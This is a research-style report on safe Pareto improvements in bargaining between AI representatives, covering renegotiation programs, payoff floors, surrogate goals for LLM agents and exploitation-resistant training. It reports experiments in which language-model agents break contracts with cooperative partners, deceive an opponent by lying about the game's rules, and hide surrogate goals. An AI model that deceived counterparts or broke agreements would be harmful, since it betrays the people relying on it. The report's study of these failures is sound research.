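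DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) lists three worries that could deter a player from pursuing an SPI. The other side might accept the SPI and then demand more. It might refuse the SPI and demand more anyway, having seen that the player is willing to make a conflict less harmful. Or both sides might want an SPI but insist on different ones.

### How two confident players miss each other

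Oesterheld and Conitzer's players can't or won't predict how their representatives will play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, studies players who do make predictions and choose whatever gives them the highest expected payoff. In its main example, the Scheduling Game, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting, which happens only if both assistants choose the same time slot.

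| What the assistants choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

The assistants are programs that read each other's code before choosing. Suppose Player 1 expects Player 2 to submit one of two programs. One always chooses slot 2. The other gives in to the program "always slot 1" by choosing slot 1, and chooses slot 2 against every other program. "Always slot 1" earns Player 1 3 against the program that gives in and 0 against the one that always chooses slot 2. No other program Player 1 could submit earns more than 1 against either. So "always slot 1" is Player 1's best choice if Player 1 thinks the chance of facing the program that gives in is above 1/3.

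If Player 2 reasons the same way, the players submit "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and both get 0. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. Here both players were wrong about each other, and either would gain by switching to the other's slot, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium.

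### A program that renegotiates

The remedy that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose is a renegotiation program. It contains a default program, which makes the player's original demand, and a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. When it meets another program, it works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program.
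2. If so, it works out the default outcome, meaning what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It looks up the replacement that each player's rule gives for that outcome.
4. If the two replacements are the same, it plays its part in the replacement.
5. If they differ, it plays its part in the default outcome.
6. If the other program is not a renegotiation program, it simply runs its own default program against it.

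Suppose the default programs are the two stubborn ones, and both rules replace any failed meeting with slot 3. The programs calculate that they would fail to meet, detect that their replacements match, and meet in slot 3, so each player gets 1 instead of 0. If Player 2's default program gives in instead, the default outcome is slot 1 and nothing changes. Whatever their default programs are, two players with the same rule do at least as well as those programs would have done, so adding the rule is an SPI. This result doesn't need the isomorphism assumption, because the programs calculate the default outcome directly instead of playing a second game that resembles the first.

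That still leaves the question of whether a player would choose such a program without knowing what the other player will submit. Proposition 2 in the paper answers yes, provided that the players are certain that nobody punishes renegotiation. This means that whenever two programs do not end up renegotiating, each responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default program inside it. A player who puts their favorite program inside a renegotiation program then faces three possibilities:

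- The other program doesn't renegotiate. The player's default program runs, the other program responds as it would have anyway, and the payoff is the same.
- The other program renegotiates, but its rule gives a different replacement. Both play the default outcome, and the payoff is again the same.
- The replacements match. The payoff is at least as high as before.

Renegotiation therefore never lowers the player's expected payoff. It may not raise that payoff, so DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also assume that an indifferent player prefers the program that offers more chances to coordinate. A player who is sure of winning might not renegotiate if the act of renegotiating reduced its payoff even slightly.

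The paper calls the no-punishment assumption mild. A renegotiation program treats opponents who don't renegotiate just as its default program would, so they have no obvious reason to treat it differently from the default. But the assumption fails in the paper's own example, where Player 2's program gives in only when it reads the exact text "always slot 1". If Player 1 puts "always slot 1" inside a renegotiation program, the text changes, Player 2's program chooses slot 2, and Player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. The proposition applies only if Player 2's program also gives in to a renegotiation program whose default is "always slot 1", which the rest of this section assumes.

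### Agreeing on which improvement to make

Proposition 2 works for any replacement rule, so it doesn't help the players choose one. Player 1 would like to replace a failed meeting with slot 1, and Player 2 would like to replace it with slot 2. Either rule would be an SPI if both players adopted it. But if each submits their own favorite, the replacements differ, the programs go back to their defaults, and both players get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They suggest that a player could accept whatever SPI the other demands, as long as it can't be safely improved further. In the Scheduling Game, a player who did this would get 1 and the other would get 3.

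The problem is more serious for some kinds of commitment than for others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested this on the 350,000 random games they had used to measure how often SPIs exist. For each game and method, they treated the choice of an SPI as a bargaining problem in which the players play the original game if they can't agree. They valued each SPI by a player's average gain, again counting all surviving default outcomes as equally likely, and checked whether both players would have the same favorite SPI.

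In the table, "both can gain" is the share of all games in which each player could gain from some SPI. The next column gives the share of those games in which the players' favorite SPIs differ. The last two columns cover only the games with different favorites and show how much of their largest possible gain players get, on average, under the other player's favorite SPI and under a compromise, the Nash bargaining solution.

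| Method | Both can gain | Favorites differ | Gain under the other's favorite | Gain under the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreement | 7.5% | 35% | 14% | 67% |
| Fixed agreement with payments | 10.1% | 53% | 10% | 55% |
| New instructions | 6.4% | 3% | 46% | 82% |
| New instructions with payments | 12.1% | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| Token game | 8.0% | 39% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 13.3% | 63% | 9% | 62% |

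New instructions, which change the payoffs that representatives pursue, cause the fewest disputes. When both players can gain, they nearly always want the same SPI, and when they don't, a player who gives in loses only about half of the possible gain. One likely reason is that new instructions allow only a limited number of ways to match up actions, while a token game usually lets the players choose from a continuous range of payoffs.

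Payments make the disputes more common and make losing one worse, because the players can then shift the gains from one to the other. Under every method in the table, the players share a favorite in about 5 or 6% of all games. So in nearly all the extra games where payments let both players gain, they also have to bargain over the gains.

Agreement is probably harder to reach in real negotiations than in this calculation, which assumes that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other. An SPI's value to a player depends on that player's private expectations about the default, which the player may misstate.

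### The worst efficient outcome as a fallback

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that under certain assumptions self-interested players will avoid the worst conflicts, but not that they will agree on the best SPI. The guarantee uses each player's Pareto meet minimum, a term they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. It is the lowest payoff that the player gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

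In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are meeting in slot 1, meeting in slot 2, and any lottery between the two. Among these, Player 1's lowest payoff is 1, in slot 2, and Player 2's lowest is 1, in slot 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each player. Slot 3 also gives each player 1, although it isn't efficient.

The players can reach this minimum without agreeing on a replacement rule in advance by submitting programs that exchange lists of acceptable outcomes. The paper's name for this is conditional set-valued renegotiation. Each program works out the default outcome as before, then lists the outcomes it would accept instead, all of which must be at least as good for both players as the default. If the lists overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs play the default.

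The players must use the same selection rule, but they have little reason to disagree about which one. If they could reach an outcome under one rule, they could also reach it under another by changing their lists, for instance by listing only that outcome. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé compare choosing the rule to choosing a programming language.

Suppose the default programs would choose different slots in the Scheduling Game, and Player 1 most wants slot 1, which gives them 3. Player 1 can keep the chance of getting 3 and gain a fallback by listing slot 1 together with every lottery that gives Player 2 no more than 1. If Player 2's list includes slot 1, the programs choose it. If Player 2 is equally ambitious and lists only outcomes that give Player 1 no more than 1, the best outcome on both lists gives each player 1.

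Accepting more would be risky. Suppose Player 1 also lists a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each player on average. A Player 2 who would have accepted slot 1 for a payoff of 1 can now strike it from the list and get 2 from the coin toss. Player 1 then gets 2 instead of 3. The smaller concessions don't create this opportunity, because none of them is worth more to Player 2 than slot 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research organization behind DiGiovanni's agenda, explains that a fallback does not reward stubbornness if it is no better for the other side than conceding everything.

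### Why accepting the fallback costs nothing

A player who always adds the fallback can sometimes do worse than without it. Suppose that against some opponent, Player 1's original list would lead to a lottery worth 2 to Player 1 and 0.8 to Player 2. If Player 1 also lists slot 3, the overlap may contain both outcomes. Neither is better for both players, so the selection rule might pick slot 3, and Player 1 would get 1 instead of 2.

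Player 1 avoids this by letting the list depend on the other program. Player 1's program first works out which outcome it would have reached with that opponent. If this outcome is worth a₁ to Player 1 and a₂ to Player 2, the program adds the outcomes that give

- Player 2 exactly the larger of a₂ and 1, and
- Player 1 at least the larger of a₁ and 1.

After a failed meeting, it adds outcomes that give Player 2 exactly 1 and Player 1 from 1 to 3. For the lottery, it adds only outcomes that give Player 2 exactly 1 and Player 1 at least 2. In other games, each player's own Pareto meet minimum replaces the 1.

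Theorem 3 in the paper shows that a player never expects to lose by adding these outcomes. Its argument has four steps:

1. If Player 2 accepts none of the added outcomes, the overlap between the lists stays the same and so does the result.
2. If Player 2 accepts some of them, the overlap grows only by outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the old result. The theorem requires a selection rule that never responds to such additions by picking something worse for either player.
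3. Player 1 therefore does at least as well as before against every opponent that Player 1 considers possible. The same is true for Player 2.
4. If both players make their additions after a failed meeting, both lists contain the outcome that gives each of them 1. Neither player can then end up with less.

The first two steps depend on another no-punishment assumption. When Player 1 adds these outcomes, Player 2's program may accept some of them, but it must not remove anything from its own list.

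Yudkowsky's compromise between players with different ideas of fairness gives the same minimum when both players follow it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the theory, notes that Yudkowsky did not prove that each player has a reason to follow the compromise, and Theorem 3 adds that proof.

The Pareto meet minimum can be low. In the summary's example, two countries can divide a territory worth 100 in any way, and a war would cost each of them 50. Giving the whole territory to one side is efficient, so the minimum is 0. The countries can expect to avoid the costs of war, but neither can count on a share of the land. In the Scheduling Game, the minimum gives the players a total of 2, half of what they would get by meeting in slot 1 or slot 2.

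DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that more rounds of renegotiation may hardly help in games where the players can't all get their best payoff at once. However many rounds there are, some beliefs that fit the theorem's assumptions lead the players to stop barely above the minimum. For example, each may expect the other to concede a little more every round and nearly everything in the last. Each then does best by making only tiny concessions, and they finish with little more than 1 each.

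### Two floors compared

A player in the Scheduling Game can also guarantee a payoff without help from the other player. If Player 1 chooses the slots with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the average payoff is 3p₁ against an opponent in slot 1, p₂ against one in slot 2, and p₃ against one in slot 3. The lowest of these payoffs is highest when all three are equal, at probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The maximin value is therefore 3/7, less than half of the Pareto meet minimum of 1.

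The higher floor holds only when both players renegotiate and accept the fallback, so it doesn't protect against an adversary. If Player 1's default is "always slot 1" and the other player submits a program that always chooses slot 2 and never renegotiates, Player 1 gets 0, which is less than even the lower floor.

A player can combine the two floors by using the maximin policy as the default program. Renegotiation replaces the default outcome only with something at least as good, so the player still averages at least 3/7 against anyone, and gets at least 1 with a partner who also accepts the fallback. However, the maximin policy is a weaker demand than "always slot 1", so the player no longer gets 3 from an opponent who would have given in to that demand.

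The Pareto meet minimum is not always the higher of the two floors, as a comparison with the report's earlier games shows.

| Game | Maximin value | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 3/7 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1/4 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/4 | 0 |
| Demand Game | 0 | −5 |

In the Stag Hunt, the only efficient outcome is for both players to hunt stag, so the theorem guarantees full cooperation. In Chicken, it guarantees only what a driver could get by swerving, but the drivers can demand more and still avoid the crash payoff of 0.

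In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The outcome where one player defects and the other cooperates is efficient, because any change would make the defector worse off. The cooperator gets 0, so the guaranteed minimum is 0, which is less than the players get by both defecting. The Demand Game has the same problem. An armed country that invades an unarmed one gets 5, its highest possible payoff, so the invasion counts as efficient, and the victim's −5 becomes the minimum. War gives each country −3, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

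A natural correction would be to ignore efficient outcomes that give a player less than the maximin value, since no player has to accept those. The minimum would then be 1/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 in the Demand Game, which is better than war. But Theorem 3 uses the uncorrected definition, so its proof would need checking under the new one.

### What if the other player reacts?

The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and choose their programs independently. Its most doubtful assumption is that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's agenda lists several objections, some of which he credits to other researchers.

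The theory assumes that players examine each other's programs closely enough to see that a willingness to renegotiate is not a sign of weakness. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an opponent might deliberately ignore such details, for fear that others could exploit its attention to them. The opponent might check only whether a program uses SPIs at all, and demand more if it does.

In the Scheduling Game, this could easily outweigh the benefits. Suppose Player 1 thinks half of all possible opponents would give in to "always slot 1". If half of those hold out once they see that Player 1 renegotiates, and refuse to renegotiate themselves, Player 1's expected payoff falls by a quarter of 3, or 0.75. The fallback raises the payoff from 0 to 1, but only against the half who would have held out anyway, so it adds at most 0.5. Player 1 would therefore do better not to renegotiate.

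The order of commitments may matter too. In the theory, neither player can influence the other's choice of program, but in practice one side may publish its commitment first, partly to influence the other. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the main argument didn't seem to depend on simultaneous choice, but says this needs a more careful check. If it is harder to give players a reason to use SPIs once one side has committed, a player who waits too long could lose the opportunity.

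A more basic objection is that the algorithm can give an opponent a reason to hold out. As the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges, the algorithm offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively. Suppose Player 2 would accept slot 1, which brings 1, because refusing means no meeting and brings 0. Once Player 1 offers the fallback, refusing also brings 1, so Player 2 loses nothing by holding out and might get slot 2 if Player 1 is willing to concede. If Player 2 does hold out, Player 1 gets 1 instead of 3, which is the punishment that Theorem 3 assumes will not happen.

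The proposed fix is for Player 1 to add the fallback only if Player 2's program is as accommodating as it would have been without the offer. A Player 2 who removes slot 1 from the list because of the fallback would then lose the fallback and get 0, while one who would have refused slot 1 anyway could still use the fallback. The agenda describes this change as apparently straightforward, but not yet formally confirmed to work.

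The repair would make the theory depend even more on transparency. Player 1 would have to verify how Player 2's program would have responded to a different program from the one it faces. That is possible for a few lines of code, but much harder for a large neural network. The condition tests for what the agenda calls participation independence, which means that a player makes the same demands as if the other side had refused the SPI. Even a perfect test of the program would not reveal whether its owner chose a stubborn program because they expected Player 1 to offer a fallback.

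## Have such policies been built into language-model agents?

Researchers have trained or instructed language models to redirect threats toward something harmless, and to cooperate while resisting exploitation. They have tested how the resulting agents behave. Nobody has proved that any of these agents is guaranteed a minimum payoff, or that giving an agent such a policy is a safe Pareto improvement.

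### Aiming threats at something harmless

A surrogate goal is a goal that people give an agent so that others will threaten it instead of what those people care about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a person who fears death threats and comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere. The victim may still pay, but if they refuse, the worst that happens is that someone makes a useless sphere. Baumann coined the term in 2017, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Oesterheld with proposing the idea in unpublished work in 2016.

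In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) use burning money as the harmless substitute. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent decides how to respond, and Bob instructs it to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as it would a threat to spend $100 on the ads.

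Suppose the market is worth $300 to each of them, the ads would cost Bob $500, and the agent gives in to the ad threat 40% of the time. The table shows what happens if the agent takes the substitute threat just as seriously, less seriously or more seriously.

| Alice's threat | Agent gives in | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ads | 40% | $60 | $420 |
| Burn $100, equally serious | 40% | $60 | $120 |
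| Burn $100, less serious | 20% | −$20 | $60 |
| Burn $100, more serious | 80% | $220 | $240 |

If the agent responds to both threats in the same way, Alice does as well by threatening to burn money as by threatening to run ads. Bob still loses the market as often as before, but he never suffers the $500 harm from the ads.

If the agent gives too little weight to burned money, Alice would lose $20 on average by threatening to burn it, so she goes back to threatening ads and Bob gains nothing. If the agent gives it too much weight, it attracts new threats. A rival who values Bob's departure at only $100 would lose $20 on average by threatening ads, but would gain $60 by threatening to burn money. Bob would then lose $240 on average to someone who would otherwise have left him alone.

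An exact match leaves Alice indifferent, so she might still choose the ads. The Center on Long-Term Risk addresses this with a more general condition called concession equivalence. The agent must be as likely to give in to a substitute threat as to an equally credible real threat, when carrying out the real threat costs the threatener a fixed multiple of what carrying out the substitute costs. A multiple slightly above 1 gives Alice a reason to prefer the substitute. If burning $95 works as well as spending $100 on ads, her average gain rises to $63 and Bob's average loss stays at $120. The agent's policy for responding to threats can meet this condition without giving the agent new preferences.

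The right match depends on facts that Bob may not know. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers threateners who know more than their target about how much a threat would damage their own reputation. Suppose running the ads would also cost Alice $40 in lost goodwill. Threatening to run them would then bring her only $36 on average, compared with $60 for threatening to burn money. An agent that matches the two threats by their price in dollars therefore makes Bob a more attractive target.

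Alice must also believe that the agent really cares about burned money. An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal in from the start. The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original goal. A surrogate goal of preventing murder would fail, because a death threat would target both goals at once.

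### Teaching a model to treat the two threats alike

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to threats of burning money the same way they respond to ordinary threats. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected most of them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company pressures a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The company threatens either to spread damaging rumors or to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumors would cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

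The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did not start with sensible responses. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made matching trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore empty ones. They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

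- **A single prompt** explains surrogate goals, tells the model to treat burned money like money spent on harming the user, and gives examples of the different kinds of threat.
- **Three-step scaffolding** uses a program that calls the model in separate conversations. The first call checks for a threat to burn money. If there is one, the second call rewrites it as an ordinary threat that costs the threatener the same. The last call responds to the rewritten text, or to the original if the first call found nothing.
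- **Scaffolding with a trained translator** works the same way, but a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on 71 pairs of threats does the rewriting.
- **Fine-tuning** trains GPT-3.5 to give the same kinds of answers to threats of burning money as models gave to the matching ordinary threats. It used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

The main measure compares the model's chance of giving in to the ordinary threat before the change with its chance of giving in to the substitute afterward. The researchers sampled up to 20 valid answers for each case, squared the difference in each scenario and averaged the squares, correcting for sampling error. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

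They also tested for side effects in 1,216 further scenarios where banknotes might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a good surrogate goal should behave in these scenarios as it did before it had the goal.

| Method | Match between the two threats | Change in behavior without a threat | Effect on ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | Lower scores for some models |
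| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | 1 to 5 points | Little or none |

Fine-tuning made responses to the two threats match slightly more closely, but scaffolding had the fewest side effects, and Oesterheld and colleagues favor it overall. Fine-tuning and scaffolding both left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. The single prompt altered those responses and made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. Scaffolding worked about as well without the trained translator as with it. With GPT-3.5, however, only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results under scaffolding, because the model refused to translate many of the threats.

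The scaffolding succeeds largely because the threat to burn money is left out of the call that decides whether to give in, so the model can't reason that the threat is harmless and hold out. If the first two calls made no mistakes, the match would be exact. When the first call finds no such threat, the model receives the original question unchanged, which is why the method has so few side effects. With a single prompt, the model must work out how it would have answered a different question while knowing that burned money doesn't hurt the user. Oesterheld and colleagues did not try the same three steps within one conversation, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from keeping them separate.

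GPT-3.5 learned more when fine-tuned on its own answers than on those of the stronger GPT-4. This fits the training's purpose, which is to preserve the model's existing responses to threats rather than improve them.

These results are averages, while an SPI requires a guarantee in every case. An average squared difference of 0.001 could come from a gap of 3 points in every scenario, or from a gap of 32 points in one scenario out of a hundred and none elsewhere. A threatener could look for that one scenario. No threatener in the experiments chose between the two threats, so the experiments show that a model can respond to both in nearly the same way, but not that anyone would switch to the harmless one.

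The models also had only two options, to give in or to refuse. A real business might answer negative ads with positive ones, and it is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. The team fine-tuned these older models in April 2024, so newer models may make fewer mistakes in detecting and translating threats.

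### Penalizing exploitation during training

Another approach is to train a model against opponents that try to exploit it. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, score a policy by

payoff − λₑ × exploitability − λ꜀ × collusion − λₓ × harm to others.

Exploitability is the average advantage that a set of adversarial opponents gains over the model. Collusion is how often the model joins a partner in harmful coordination, such as keeping auction bids low. The last penalty covers losses from problems such as failed negotiations and inefficient auctions. The three weights vary by game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they are 2.4, 1.0 and 1.8.

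Arumugam and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, first on examples of expert play and then by reinforcement learning against other players. The games were an eight-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated auction, two kinds of negotiation and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. The table gives the exploitability scores, where lower is better.

| Game | Model | Original | After expert examples | After full training |
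|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Negotiation, one issue | Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| Negotiation, one issue | Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| Negotiation, several issues | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
| Negotiation, several issues | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
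| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

(For Gemma in the Prisoner's Dilemma, another table in the paper gives 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703. Either way, full training did not improve on the original model.)

Full training made the models less exploitable than the originals in five of the ten cases and more exploitable in four. The best result was for Gemma in negotiation over several issues, where the average payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93 while exploitability stayed low. The expert examples made models easier to exploit in only about half the cases, according to figures from Arumugam and colleagues, although they write that this happened in every game.

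The Prisoner's Dilemma scores can be read as counts of the rounds in which a model cooperated while its opponent defected. In this version, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5, so each such round adds 5/8, or 0.625, to the average gap over eight rounds. Qwen's scores would match playing a constant defector and cooperating in all eight rounds at first, then in five, then in two. Gemma's 0.625 matches one such round, which is also what tit-for-tat loses to a constant defector by cooperating first. On this reading, Gemma had almost nothing left to learn about resisting a defector.

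The penalties probably didn't cause the improvements. The training method has the model play the same game several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. In the printed algorithm, every attempt in a group receives the same penalty, so the penalty cancels out and can't affect what the model learns. Suppose two attempts earn 3 and 1, and the penalty is 2. Their scores become 1 and −1, but the first is still 1 above the average and the second 1 below, as they were without the penalty.

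Arumugam and colleagues write that they avoid this problem by measuring exploitability separately for each attempt, but the printed algorithm doesn't include that step. They also report no training run without the penalties, so the gains may come from practice alone.

Even a working penalty would not guarantee a payoff floor. It covers only the chosen adversaries, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma are one that always defects and one that alternates. It also lets the model accept more exploitability in return for a higher payoff elsewhere. In Kuhn poker, a score of zero means that the adversaries in the set gained no advantage on average. The game is small enough for a computer to find the worst possible opponent exactly, but Arumugam and colleagues do not report doing this. Qwen's score reached zero partway through training, but by the end it had risen to 0.847, worse than before training began.

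### Training models to reciprocate

Tewolde and colleagues got untrained models to cooperate by changing the rules of the game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained the models instead. They showed that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models from several families greedy, even when the models initially tend to cooperate. They then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which rewards reciprocity.

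An action's "advantage" is how much better things went after it than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(now) + βγ × A₂(now) × (discounted sum of the agent's past A₁),

where A₂ is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ discounts time. If the agent has done well recently, the sum is positive, and training favors actions that help the other player. If the agent has done badly, training favors actions that hurt them. The calculation needs the other player's rewards, but only during training.

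Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times in each of three games. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma with its name and familiar labels removed. In the second, players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In the third, called Trust-and-Split, players exchange messages and then divide coins. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors card, and the player with the winning card values each coin at 10 and the other at 1. Both do best in the long run if they report their cards honestly and let the player with the winning card take all the coins.

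A player who always claims everything gets at least half the items, which guarantees an average of 82.5 in the item game and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split. The table compares these maximin values with the measured results. The first score in each cell belongs to the player named first.

| Players | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two reciprocating agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
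| Reciprocating agent and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Reciprocating agent and unconditional cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The reciprocating agents achieved most of the gains from cooperation and stayed close to the floor against greedy players, falling below it by 0.5 and 1.3 on average. They also exploited unconditional cooperators. Without the extra term, the agents became greedy in all the test runs, and the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0 a round.

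Piche and colleagues then trained new opponents to maximize their own payoff against a fixed agent. In Trust-and-Split, one such opponent learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, run with low reasoning effort. It sometimes did this by lying about the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors win, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The new opponents trained against the reciprocating agents learned to cooperate.

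This is a harder test than a fixed set of adversaries because the opponent searches for weaknesses. But a failed search does not prove that none exist, and Piche and colleagues describe their evidence for robustness as empirical rather than a worst-case guarantee. The training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

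### Keeping an agreement once it is made

Agents may also agree to cooperate and then fail to do so. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over several weeks, with nothing forcing either side to comply. The models faced uncertain prices, spoilage and lost deliveries.

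The models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling them not to, or adding institutional incentives, lowered the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1% but also considerably reduced their payoffs. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairs of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides.

Sajja and colleagues define a "rational conditional complier" as a standard of comparison. It keeps the contract as long as the other side appears to, and switches to its best defense once it sees a violation. This policy combines cooperation with self-protection but doesn't guarantee the maximin value, because a customer who pays in advance has already lost the money when the supplier fails to deliver.

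### Testing for commitments that rule out an SPI

A model that can carry out an SPI when instructed may still make a commitment that prevents one. For example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource before learning that the other has done the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models make or recommend such commitments and whether they fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help.

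Other planned tests of models' reasoning would check whether a model that has read a definition of an SPI can recognize one, whether it makes clear mistakes about other parties' incentives, and whether it treats disputed questions as settled. They would also check whether a model facing a high-stakes decision looks into SPIs before committing itself. The tests would begin with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and finally to existing simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy. The researchers also want to see whether simply giving a model material about SPIs improves its behavior.

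A safety rule could also block an SPI. Suppose a developer forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a conflict cut the system off from every human who could approve a change, it could not adopt a surrogate goal when it needed one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that case.

The plan, published in 2026, gives one preliminary example of a failure and no failure rates. Its authors otherwise rely on their experience that current models reason poorly about SPIs, even with substantial background material. They expect clear failures in perhaps a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and they don't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones. They warn that training models to avoid these failures could backfire, for instance by making the models put off commitments that an SPI needs.

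## Does making conflict cheaper invite harder bargaining?

Most safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) make failed bargaining less harmful, and their guarantee holds only if the players bargain as they would have without them. But a player who expects failure to do less harm has a reason to demand more. Economists call this problem moral hazard. For example, a cyclist with theft insurance may take less care to lock the bike.

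### Demanding more because failure costs less

Suppose Alice and Bob must divide a resource worth 100. Alice names the share she wants, and Bob's representative either accepts the rest or refuses. A refusal leads to a fight that destroys the whole resource. The representative is certain to accept 50 and has a 75% chance of accepting 40. Demanding 60 would therefore bring Alice 45 on average, so she demands 50, which she is certain to get.

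Then an SPI becomes possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one kind in which the players agree to honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if bargaining fails. Suppose each player then gets 30 on average after a refusal. Bob's representative is still 75% likely to accept 40, because the agreement requires it to bargain as if a refusal led to a real fight. If Alice expects Bob to take part, demanding 60 now gives her an average of 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5, so she demands 60.

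| Situation | Alice's demand | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects an SPI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Alice expects an SPI and Bob takes part | 60 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Alice expects an SPI and Bob refuses it | 60 | 45 | 30 |

Compared with the first row, Bob loses 12.5 and Alice gains 2.5 if he takes part, and both lose if he refuses. Yet the SPI does no harm once Alice has made her demand. If she demands 60, Bob gets 37.5 by taking part instead of 30. He loses overall because Alice expected an SPI when she chose her demand.

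Whether Alice bargains harder also depends on the size of the improvement. She raises her demand only if a failed negotiation is worth more than 20 to her, so a less generous SPI would not have led her to raise it.

### Two conditions on demands

DiGiovanni expects players to join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. His 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives two ways to make this precise. Both start from demand preservation, which means applying the SPI to a player's program leaves the program's demands unchanged. In his example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation programs, both keep these demands but replace the doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control.

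Demand preservation isn't enough, because a player can choose a greedier program to begin with. The two conditions therefore also restrict the choice of program:

- **Participation independence:** the player's program is the one they would have chosen if the others had used their original programs, without the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the player's program is the one they would have chosen if they had believed that the others would do so.

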